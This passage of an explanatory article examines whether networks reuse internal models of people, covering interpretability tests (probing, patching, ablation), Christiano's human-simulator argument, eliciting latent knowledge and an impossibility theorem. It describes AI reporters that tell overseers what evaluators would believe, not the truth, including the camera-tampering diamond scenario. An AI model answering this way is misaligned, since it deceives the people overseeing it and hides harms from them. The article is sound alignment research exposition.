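# Whether neural networks reuse latent functions, such as models of human behaviour, inside their world models

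## What it means for a network to reuse a function

People produced much of the data that neural networks learn from, including text, purchases and moves in games. To predict this data well, a network must compute what a given person would say, buy or play. Developers often then train the same network for a second task, such as imitating a person, answering questions or forecasting how a judge will rule. It is an open question whether the network reuses its existing computation for the second task or learns a separate one. The answer matters for AI safety, partly because a network trained to report the truth could instead become a *human simulator*, which outputs what a human would say, if it already has a model of humans that it can reuse.

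Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using numbers set during training (the *weights*), and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are the network's *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total, the *residual stream*, from which later layers read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the state after any layer as the sum of the initial representation of the input and everything the layers so far have added.

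Training usually has two stages. In *pre-training*, a network learns to predict a very large body of data; a language model learns to predict the next piece of ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller or narrower set, such as examples of helpful replies. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, so the new behaviour can use any function the network learned in pre-training, but it does not have to.

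Researchers use *causal interventions* to find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. They change an activation or a weight and measure what happens to the output. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run, a method called *activation patching*. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. *Ablation* instead removes a component to test whether the behaviour survives without it. A *circuit* is the set of components that such interventions identify as together producing one behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit is rarely small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for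 it all at once.

### World models and latent functions

"World model" is a loose term, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) observes that it often stands for an ambition rather than a definite object. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a criterion that experimenters can test. Let a world W produce data X through some process of observation α, and let a network f turn the data into outputs Y. Cut the network at a layer, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁: the first part turns data into activations Z, and the second part turns those activations into the output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

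φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

We can describe the world directly, or we can observe it, run the first part of the network on the observation, and read the description off the activations. The criterion holds if both methods give the same description.

Their example is a 2017 network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron in it tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The world includes the reviewers and their feelings, M is the reviewer's sentiment, φ is a human's judgement of that sentiment, and g just looks up that neuron's value.

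As it stands the criterion would let almost anything through, so Li and colleagues add conditions:

- φ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. Otherwise one could pick any g at all and declare whatever it returns to be the model.
- The world model must be *learned*: no equally simple function may extract M from the raw data. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a linear map inside a language model may owe nothing to the network.
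- It must be *emergent*: no simple function may extract M from the output. If the task is to label sentiment, finding sentiment inside the network is no surprise.
- It must be *causal*: some aspect of the output must depend on M. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and got negative text, then fixed it at one and got positive text.

A world model may also be *local*, valid only for some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. They expect the equation to hold at most approximately, because a network can mix a world model with cruder rules of thumb. They do not consider accurate prediction enough to show that a system has a world model. For example, a program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table predicts the board perfectly but contains no model of the game.

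A *world model* here is the part of a network's internal computation that represents the state of whatever produced its data and that the network uses to produce its outputs. The second condition, which is causal, matters most for the question of reuse. Li and colleagues deal only with states, such as a reviewer's mood, and leave the effects of actions to later work. Predicting a person takes something more like a procedure. A *latent function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a network computes internally as a step towards something else. A *human model* is a latent function that predicts what a person, or people of some kind, would believe, say or do.

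### Reuse, copies and shortcuts

Suppose a network computes a latent function h while doing one task, then learns a second task for which h would be useful. Its output on the first task has the form r₁(h(s₁(x))), where s₁ prepares the input x for h and r₁ turns the result into an output. Three things can happen in the second task.

A network *reuses* a function h when its output on a second task is r₂(h(s₂(x))), where s₂ converts the input x into an input for h and r₂ converts the result into the output, and the same weights compute h for both tasks. Changing h therefore changes the behaviour on both. In a *copy*, the second task instead uses h′, which computes the same function from separate weights. A *shortcut* is a rule that matches the function's outputs on the training data without computing the function.

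A made-up shop serves as an illustration. A network forecasts the shop's sales from its price list, and it has learned that one customer, Ann, buys an item whenever the price is below 40. Developers then fine-tune it to answer questions as Ann would. In the fine-tuning data every item that Ann turned down happened to carry the word "premium", and no item that she accepted did. Once the fine-tuning is over, an experimenter finds the threshold in the weights that produce the sales forecast and changes it from 40 to 60. The forecast now counts Ann as a buyer at 50. What the network replies when someone asks it, as Ann, about a premium item at 50 depends on what it learned:

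| What the network learned | Reply about a premium item at 50, after the edit | Reply about a premium item at 30, with or without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | No | Yes |
| Shortcut ("refuse anything premium") | No | No |

The edit separates reuse from the other two cases, but it cannot separate a copy from a shortcut. To do that, the experimenter can test an input on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, here a cheap item with the unlucky label, or look for a second threshold that, when edited, changes the replies but not the forecast. The edit also has to come after fine-tuning, because training on Ann's real answers might otherwise push the threshold back to 40.

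Even a clear "yes" in the middle column establishes reuse only of the part that the experimenter edited. The network might use the same stored threshold for both tasks but compare it with the price in two separate places, so that the tasks share only the threshold. A network could also combine the old function with the "premium" rule, and its replies would then shift only part of the way.

Instead of reusing a function, a network can learn separate copies of it or rely on shortcuts. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) found small networks that learned the same addition twice rather than sharing it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that networks can also memorise a whole dataset or rely on surface statistics. In experiments from *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), language models probably used a shortcut to answer questions about the language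 of someone's hometown. Such questions seem to require identifying the town and then its language. The models still answered correctly after the researchers deleted the knowledge needed to identify the town, perhaps because "hometown" and "language" together suggest "mother tongue".

### Four kinds of evidence

No parameter in a real network is labelled as Ann's threshold, so evidence for reuse has to be indirect. The weakest evidence is that the function's output can be read from the activations during the second task. The evidence is stronger if changing that output changes the network's behaviour on the second task, and stronger still if the effects of editing or damaging the network carry over from one task to the other. The strongest evidence is that the function's characteristic errors appear in the second task on new inputs.

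Researchers usually read activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. A probe might recover "Ann would buy" while the network answers as Ann. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard objection that a probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the network uses that property in its own predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to dropping the letters of a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

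Experiments have found this gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes recovered little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found that many of the features a truth-detecting probe relied on had little effect on a language model's own true-or-false answers.

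The "emergent" condition exposes a further problem for human models. When the task is to answer as Ann, the output is Ann's answer, so any network that does the task well will hold that answer near its final layer, whether it used a reused function, a separate copy or a shortcut. A probe is more informative when the second task requires Ann's choice only as an intermediate step.

Intervening on activations answers the pond objection. Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation for "Ann would buy" with one from a run at a different price. If the reply flips, the network was using information at that location. But a separate copy of the function may have produced the activation, so the patch shows that the second task uses Ann's choice without showing which weights computed it.

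A successful patch can also be misleading. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues' finding that patching can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. Its own remedy is to compare the measured effect with that of an arbitrary disturbance of the same size at the same place. Comparisons between tasks can mislead too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that components selected on one task also mattered in another, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The overlap might therefore lie in how the network produces that answer (a common r, in the notation above) rather than in how it weighs the evidence.

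Failed interventions are just as hard to interpret. A transformer may write and read the same information at several layers. Li and colleagues report that editing the internal board of Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, had some effect at one layer and worked better across several. Redundant components cause a related problem. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that if several components each carry enough signal to settle a decision, patching any one of them flips the decision, while ablating any one has no effect. A network with two copies of Ann could behave this way.

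A carry-over test directly examines whether two tasks share one function or use separate copies of it. The experimenter changes or damages the part of the network used for the first task, then measures performance on the second. Published edits of this kind give mixed results. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested methods for rewriting a single fact inside a model and found that they often failed to update the facts that follow from it. The model may store those other facts separately, or the editing methods may just be crude.

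Carry-over can also happen when no function is reused. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) describes an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, after which a model may answer "Syria" even to a question about language. The paper attributes such spillover to facts being stored in similar places in the weights, whether or not they are logically connected. Two tasks can also share components without sharing a function. In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018), simulated evolution produced an agent that used the same two internal neurons to catch circles while avoiding lines and to balance a pole. Damage to those neurons would presumably harm both skills, yet neither skill is a step in the other. A carry-over test should therefore check that the second task changes in the predicted direction, as when Ann starts accepting things at 50, and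 that unrelated tasks stay as they were. For the same reason, a count of shared components is not enough to show that a function is reused, even when the overlap is as large as the roughly 78% of attention heads that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found in common between two task circuits.

To show that two functions are separate, neuroscientists look for a *double dissociation*: one injury impairs the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test to artificial networks. Backup strategies complicate the test. If the network can fall back on the "premium" rule when Ann's threshold is damaged, its replies may stay the same even though they normally depend on the damaged function.

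That leaves errors. Correct answers say little about how a system reached them, since every good method gives the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes this point about comparing image classifiers with people, and measures *error consistency*, meaning whether two systems are right and wrong on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. With o as the observed share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and e as the share expected if their errors were independent, the measure is

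κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Two systems that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of inputs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree in this way on 91%, κ is 0.5. Psychologists similarly use what Low (2016) calls "signature limits", the telltale failings of a low-level process, to work out which way of reading other minds a person is using.

Suppose the sales network wrongly predicts that Ann buys umbrellas at any price, and the fine-tuning data includes no questions to her about umbrellas. If the network then accepts an umbrella at 90 when answering as Ann, it is unlikely to be using a shortcut learned from her answers. A shared error like this would rarely arise by chance, and it appears without anyone disturbing the network, so it can't be a side effect of an intervention.

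Shared mistakes could still come from a copy, because a duplicate of the old function would inherit its errors. Similar systems can also make the same mistakes independently. For example, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) found that children and adults misjudge the same distorted images. The best test is therefore to introduce an unusual mistake into the sales computation after fine-tuning, so that no existing copy can contain it. If the mistake then appears in Ann's answers about items absent from both training sets, while unrelated answers don't change, reuse is by far the most likely explanation.

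### Predicting others with one's own policy

An agent can also use its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to predict somebody else. Philosophers of mind call this simulation theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes it, a person takes their own decision-making system "off-line", feeds it another person's situation and treats the result as a prediction. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to software agents. Each agent uses two networks with the same weights, one to choose its own actions and one to infer its partner's goal.

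This is reuse, but in the opposite direction from the shop example, where the network uses a model of someone else to produce its own output. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) is closer to the shop example. It uses one module that learns to predict the opponent and a second that takes this prediction as an input when choosing a move. The agent still responds to the other player, though, rather than answering in their place as the shop network does for Ann.

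A network may predict Ann with its own policy, or it may use a model of Ann to make its own choices. An intervention may not distinguish the two, because changing a shared computation changes both the predictions and the choices in either case. The order of learning and the pattern of errors are more informative. An agent that predicts Ann with its own policy will tend to attribute its own tastes to her, and retraining that policy will change its predictions of her. A network that answers with a model of Ann will apply her threshold in its own answers. A network that has only been pre-trained on other people's behaviour has learned to predict choices but has not been trained to make its own, so at the start of fine-tuning the models available for it to reuse are those of other people.

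## The argument that reusing a model of people is the simplest solution

A pre-trained network may already contain a model of the people who will later label its training data. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that using this model could be the simplest way for the network to learn to answer questions. He was examining a hope he had often heard from machine-learning researchers, that a network trained on questions people can answer reliably will also answer harder questions honestly.

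In his example, a network receives video from the last few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who know what happened next supply the training answers. The network could learn either of two policies that fit these answers:

- A *direct translator* works out what will happen and puts the relevant part of its world model into words.
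- A human simulator also works out what will happen, but then predicts what the people who label the data would say about it.

Christiano originally called the direct translator the intended policy and the human simulator the instrumental policy. They give the same answers whenever the labellers are right. But if someone blackmails Alice and the labellers would not notice, a direct translator whose world model includes the blackmail reports it, while a human simulator with the same world model leaves it out.

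Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the human simulator. The first is that if the labellers make predictable mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better, and even a small advantage in fit becomes decisive once the dataset is large enough. The second depends on reuse and applies even if the data is perfect.

### Counting bits

Christiano compared the two policies by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a network down. Under a *simplicity prior*, a network that takes k bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ before any data come in, so each extra bit halves that probability. In his illustrative figures, the world model takes a trillion bits, and the rules for translating it into natural language take another 10,000 because they have to define what words mean. A human simulator doesn't need these rules, because its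 world model already includes people who know what words mean. It only has to specify where in that model to find the labellers' answers, which Christiano put at 1,000 bits.

The direct translator then takes N + 10,000 bits to describe, and the human simulator takes N + 1,000. If both fit the data equally well, the prior makes the simulator 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. The size of the world model makes no difference, because N cancels out.

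The simulator has this advantage because it reuses the network's existing model of the labellers. If it needed a separate copy, its description would have to include that copy, and a usable model of a person probably takes far more than 9,000 bits. The direct translator would then be the simpler policy.

But reuse might make the translator cheaper as well. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, restated the problem for a network that builds a world model W, draws conclusions from it by logical deduction, and then turns the conclusions into an answer. One function, f₊, translates the conclusions into words. Another, f₋, searches them for a statement of the form "the human answers a to question q" and outputs a. Write K(f | W) for the number of bits it takes to specify f once W is available. Since both networks contain W, the comparison comes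 down to

K(f₊ | W) against K(f₋ | W).

By using 10,000 bits, Christiano effectively assumes that the translator gets little help from W. Hubinger thought it very plausible that W helps a lot, because a world model that includes people has to include a great deal about language, which f₊ could use. In that case, a plain simplicity prior would favour the two policies about equally.

He described two situations in which this would fail. The model of people might work at the level of neurons, with no easy way to read word meanings off it. Or it might contain an explicit procedure for how people turn facts into words, but with their mistakes built in. The simplest f₊ would then copy the mistakes along with the meanings and behave just like f₋. Hubinger assumed for the rest of his analysis that the problem was real. How much of the 9,000-bit gap exists in a real network depends on how that network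 represents people, which cannot be determined from a bit count.

### Two heads and a discount

Christiano's remedy was to offset the translator's complexity with savings elsewhere in the network. A network with an ordinary direct translator specifies language twice, once in the translation rules and once in its model of how people talk. If the translation rules could help determine that model, the network would take fewer bits to specify.

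He imagined a network with one world model and two output *heads*, which are final parts that read from the same earlier layers. One head is a direct translator and the other is a human simulator. The procedure for choosing the network has two stages and uses a set of questions that the developers are confident people answer correctly.

1. In the first stage, choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 bits for the half model and 11,000 for the heads.
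2. In the second stage, choose the other half of the world model, including the people. Reject any choice for which the two heads disagree on the trusted questions, and draw again until they agree.

The rejection step is where the saving comes from. Without it, the second stage picks one option out of 2^(N/2), which takes N/2 bits. If only a fraction p of the options passes the test, there are fewer to choose from, and picking one takes N/2 − log₂(1/p) bits. The heads agree only when the people in the world model use language correctly. Christiano supposed that a randomly chosen model of people does so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same probability with which a randomly chosen translator gets language right. The test then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

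(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This equals the complexity of the plain human simulator, so the remedy makes the two solutions equally complex. Christiano did not think it could do better. A network can always satisfy the test by making one head identical to the other, so the test can offset at most the complexity of the translator.

The tie depends on a random world model being no more likely to use language correctly than a random draw from the simplicity prior. Suppose instead that one random model of people in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ uses language correctly. The test would then save only 6,000 bits, the total would be N + 5,000, and the human simulator would be simpler again. Christiano gave an extreme example in which the world model simulates physics from the Big Bang until language users evolve and take over. Almost anything such a world produces will use language well, so requiring correct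 language rules out very little. He expected to handle such cases by other means but did not work them out. The trusted questions also have to be varied enough that nearly every wrong model of people fails at least one.

A tie still leaves the outcome open, so Christiano added a second way of labelling the data. In the simple process, a person on the scene answers the question. In the complex process, the developers use extra cameras, more people and help from AI systems to find the right answer, and they include some cases in which the simple process gets it wrong. The first head has to match the complex labels on all of the data. The two heads have to agree only on the part where the simple labels are right. If predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000, the main candidates compare as follows:

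| First head | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Predicts simple labels | N + 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Predicts complex labels | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Direct translator | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Predicts complex labels | N + 2,000 |
| Direct translator | Direct translator | N + 10,000 |

The pairing Christiano wanted comes out 1,000 bits ahead. Pairing a head that predicts complex labels with one that predicts simple labels would be a dangerous alternative. This pairing takes at least 2,000 bits before any saving from the test, so it loses only if the test saves it less than 1,000 bits. The saving could plausibly be that small if the complex process usually confirms what the person on the scene said. Christiano called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that many of the specifics would hold up.

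The labels also have to be nearly perfect, or the human simulator will fit them better after all. Christiano suggested that developers compare pairs of answers and train on a comparison only when they are confident that one answer is worse. With this approach, an error matters only if the network represents the fact that the labellers missed. For example, if the labellers miscount the chairs in a room because one is hidden behind another, and the network doesn't represent the hidden chair either, the error does not push training towards the simulator.

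### Problems with the two-headed network

Hubinger tested the proposal by playing an attacker who looks for a human simulator that is simpler than the network Christiano wanted. One attack exploits the agreement test itself. The test lets a network impose a condition on the second stage without adding complexity, and that condition need not be agreement about language. A human simulator could instead require that the network be able to predict the rest of each input in the dataset from one part of it. Most of the world model would have to be right for that to hold, probably including its model of language. The simulator could therefore specify most of its world model with less complexity. If a translator imposed the same condition, its model of language would already be fixed, so adding the agreement test would not make it any simpler.

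To block this attack, the developers could drop the dataset from the test and require agreement on every possible input. But people would be wrong about many of those inputs, so the test would have to excuse any question that the modelled person could not understand. The simplest way to pass would then be to model people who understand nothing, since every question would be excused and the heads would never have to agree. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to the revised version. In a subtler variant, the network models people who always prevent some event, such as anyone living for a million years, so it never has to work out what they would say about that event.

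A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a more basic objection about what the heads share. Suppose the two heads share no weights and have to compute the same function. Drawing their weights at random until they do means drawing the same function twice, so the probability of ending up with a given function is proportional to the square of its original probability. The test would then only strengthen the existing preference for simple heads. In Christiano's example, squaring would turn a disadvantage of 9,000 bits into one of 18,000.

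Hubinger agreed that this would happen if the procedure chose the shared world model first and the heads second. In the intended procedure, the heads are chosen first, which leaves the model of people to be chosen in the part that both heads read from. The heads can therefore remain different functions that give the same answers only because the people in the shared model speak correctly. He also said that none of his complexity arguments would work for two separate networks that could not reuse each other's weights. The reader accepted the clarification but still saw no reason to expect the reuse to save as much complexity as the translator adds, and the two left that question open.

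### When the human is also a trained approximation

Christiano described a harder case, in which people are something like trained networks. Let f, with parameters θ₁, be the right way to answer questions. A human is a model H with parameters θ₂. Some learning process has adjusted θ₂ until H gives nearly the same answers as f in familiar situations, but H makes mistakes in unfamiliar ones. Developers train a new network to answer as f would, without copying H's mistakes.

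But the network has to learn θ₂ anyway to predict other things people do. In the simplest version, the data include scans of human brains, so the network gets θ₂ directly. Once it has θ₂, it needs to learn almost nothing more to answer with H, while answering with f requires learning θ₁ as well.

There ought to be some way to economise, because θ₂ is the result of a search for something close to f. Someone who fully understood the learning process could probably reconstruct f from θ₂, so θ₁ and θ₂ together contain little more information than θ₂ alone. What is missing is a usable way to write both down in about the space that θ₂ takes. The obvious candidate stores f and then reruns the learning process that produced H. Christiano saw three obstacles:

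- Rerunning the learning process for every question would take far too much computation. The network would have to do the work once and share the result across many questions, and he did not know what that would look like.
- The rerun needs the starting point of the human's learning, which is as large as θ₂ itself. This may be less serious than it looks, since many starting points could lead to the same θ₂ and the network needs only one of them.
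- Human learning, if it includes cultural and biological evolution, may have taken much more computation than the whole training of the network. If so, any method that reproduces it is hopeless.

The two-headed network avoids the joint representation by storing θ₁ and θ₂ separately and reducing its measured complexity to reflect their agreement. To calculate that reduction, training has to determine how unusual θ₂ is, meaning how few alternative models of people would agree with f as well as θ₂ does. A network that learns about people by trial and error goes through many of these alternatives, but a network could instead read θ₂ off brain scans without trying any. Christiano concluded that the developers would need a separate search through possible models of people, which he did not know how to build.

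The case matters for reuse because it counters a natural objection to the bit count, that a good model of people already contains everything a translator needs. The model may contain that information in a form no efficient network can extract, while the human's own answers are available immediately.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the same choice between policies and describes more explicitly how a human simulator works. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches for sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because somebody has tampered with the camera, so the developers add a *reporter*, a second head that reads the predictor's internal computation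 and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to judge correctly.

Suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with *Bayes nets*, graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator computes the human's nodes from the predictor's, for instance by looping over the points in space until it finds the diamond. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then runs inference in the human's net to compute what someone who saw the video would believe, and bases its answer on that. If a robber has put a convincing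 picture in front of the camera, its answer will be that the diamond is safe.

Unlike the human simulator in the bit count, this one specifies the human's net itself instead of pointing to a model of people inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters because this simulator seems more complex than the translator, which only has to define the concepts in the question and can leave out the relations between them. But for a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes the simpler reporter even without reusing the predictor's model of people, because its size depends only on the human's net, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor's net. A predictor that represents rigid bodies is easy to translate into statements about how many people are in a room, but one that represents atoms or fields may need a much longer translation.

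Christiano wrote out a similar comparison elsewhere. Let ω be the video and q the question. The human has a set of possible world states s, a prior P over them, and a rule O for the video that each state would produce. P′, O′ and s′ are the network's counterparts, and c maps the network's states onto the human's. The translator and the simulator then compute

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))) and Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

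The translator needs c, and the simulator needs P and O. If c is more complicated than P and O together, the simulator is simpler even when the network has no other use for a model of people. Finding that a network imitates human judgement would therefore not prove that it had reused anything. If the predictor does contain a model of people, reusing it makes the simulator even simpler. Christiano and colleagues warn that sharing weights between reporter and predictor could bias training towards imitation.

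Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator must run inference through the human's net, whereas the translator can look up the result of inference the predictor has already done. This advantage could grow with the predictor, since a better predictor does more of the inference. But looking things up among 10¹³ nodes could also be slow, and the training questions might require only easy inference from the human's net. The researchers found this counterexample weaker than the one against the complexity penalty, and left open the possibility that a well-chosen dataset would make translation the faster policy.

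Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Early in the computation, the predictor may have established that people will keep believing the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can finish sooner if it stops at the first proof that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is, so in this case it would say "safe" before the predictor had worked out whether the theft would happen.

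One entry in the prize competition for solutions targeted the human model more directly. It would penalise a reporter whose answers help to predict what people will believe, since a human simulator's answers are themselves such predictions. However, true answers also help, because people usually believe the diamond is in the vault when it is. The truthful reporter and the human simulator give identical answers to the training questions, so they receive the same penalty. The penalty could separate them only in cases where people are wrong, and even then, knowing what really happened helps to predict what people will think.

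### A formal impossibility result

All of these penalties are meant to break a tie between two policies that behave identically in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a theorem about what can happen if the tie remains. The paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that show how the variables in an environment affect one another, which decisions an agent makes, what it observes beforehand, and what it is rewarded for.

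In their setting an agent receives a question about a variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and gives an answer D. An evaluator E, who may see different evidence, forms a best guess about Y. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model and observations. An *evaluation simulator* gives the evaluator's best guess instead. It is a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

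The environment can also change, for example when the code starts to contain bugs too subtle for the evaluator. Each possible version of the environment is a *distribution*, and the developers can train only on some set S of them. An agent is *robustly capable* on S if it behaves optimally under every distribution in S. The theorem has four premises:

1. The training objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
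2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on any distribution in S.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some distribution outside S.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S. As far as the developers know, it may produce any of them.

The strategy may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In the proof, one reward is for honest answers and the other is for matching the evaluator. The two rewards have the same optimal policies on S, so an agent that always pursues the second is also robustly capable by the standard of the first. By the fourth premise, training may produce this agent, which repeats the evaluator's errors on the distribution where the evaluator makes them.

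The model relies on several simplifying assumptions. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that makes c large. The agent is never wrong about what it observes. Each question is about the value of a single variable, in a language everyone shares, and the agent answers with one best guess rather than probabilities.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It concludes that training *may* produce a simulator, without estimating how likely that is, and it depends mostly on the premise of indifference. Two networks that behave identically on the training data can have very different chances of emerging from training. Christiano's bit count is an argument about those chances, and a penalty that favoured translators would make a training strategy non-indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem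 also doesn't specify how the agent arrives at the evaluator's guess. The agent could reuse a model of the evaluator, use a copy, or rely on a shortcut.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for flawed training data. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. This result makes Christiano's first reason exact, but it holds only for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision for one reward, the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and the answer affects nothing except the reward. It also assumes perfect optimisation. A real network that falls slightly short of the optimum could answer honestly and incur a small loss on the questions where the evaluator is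 wrong.

### Bits, weights and computation

The bit count predicts the result of training only if training favours short descriptions. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that "spending bits" makes sense for a procedure that draws networks at random and rejects the bad ones, but not for *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's initial weights in small steps. Christiano linked the two by treating gradient descent as if it penalised the squared distance between the final and initial weights.

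A squared-distance penalty differs from a count of bits because splitting a change across stages reduces the total. Moving a weight by 1 in a single stage gives a penalty of 1, but moving it by half in each of two stages gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A two-stage procedure would therefore spread every change over both stages, whereas Christiano's accounting requires the heads in the first stage and the people in the second. Christiano acknowledged this mismatch. Hubinger pointed out that it disappears if the penalty is the unsquared distance, which totals 1 either way, but he did not claim that this describes real networks any better.

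If fine-tuning is penalised for moving away from the pre-trained weights, the original argument depends on how far the weights have to move. Connecting the output to an existing model of people might take only a small change, but so might connecting it to an existing representation of where the diamond is, particularly in a language model, which has already learned to put facts into words. The advantage of 9,000 bits has no obvious counterpart here, and experiments are needed to determine the actual biases of gradient descent.

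Running a model of people also takes computation, which description length ignores. In Christiano's original example, the human simulator works out what will happen and then what a labeller would say about it. The translator can skip the second step, although it has to carry out the translation. Pre-training may not remove the need for that second step. A network can represent Alice's evening before anyone asks about it, but it can't work out the labeller's answer until it has the question. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces. If too few remain to model the labeller after it has worked out the situation, training could favour the translator despite its longer description, or a shortcut such as a rough rule about what people tend to say.

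## Whether training and greater capability favour reuse

Besides Christiano's bit counts, evidence on whether training favours reuse comes from theorems about what simple or competent networks must represent, and from measurements of how small a change fine-tuning needs to make to a network.

### Many tasks and one representation

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, by Zhang, Chen and Chen, proves that a preference for simple functions can make a network share one representation across tasks, given enough tasks. Every variable in the proof is a bit, either +1 or −1. Hidden bits z generate the observed bits x, and different settings of z always produce different x. Any function of such bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest product. For example, x₁ + x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. A network with a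 *low-degree bias* learns the solution whose parts have the lowest total degree among all those that fit the training data.

Suppose, for example, that Bob and Ann each either buy an item (+1) or don't (−1). Bob's choice is z₁ and Ann's is z₂. The data contain Bob's choice, x₁ = z₁, and whether the two chose alike, x₂ = z₁z₂, so Ann's choice is x₁x₂. The network has up to four tasks: predict Ann's choice (z₂), the sum of the two choices (z₁ + z₂), their difference (z₁ − z₂), and a sum that counts Ann's choice twice (z₁ + 2z₂). Each task has degree 2 in the observed bits, x₁ and x₂, but degree 1 in the hidden bits, z₁ and z₂. Recovering the hidden bits adds 1 to the total degree for Bob's choice and 2 for Ann's, however many tasks use them.

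| Number of tasks | Total degree if the network learns each task separately | Total degree if it recovers both choices first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The general result has the same form. For a single task, a shared representation never lowers the total degree. For n tasks and d hidden bits, it lowers the total by at least

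(s₁ + … + sₙ) − d²,

where sᵢ is the reduction in the degree of task i once the hidden bits are available, and d² is an upper limit on the degree of recovering them. Some tasks have a negative sᵢ. Whether Ann and Bob chose alike is simply x₂, with degree 1, but it has degree 2 when the network computes it from their two choices.

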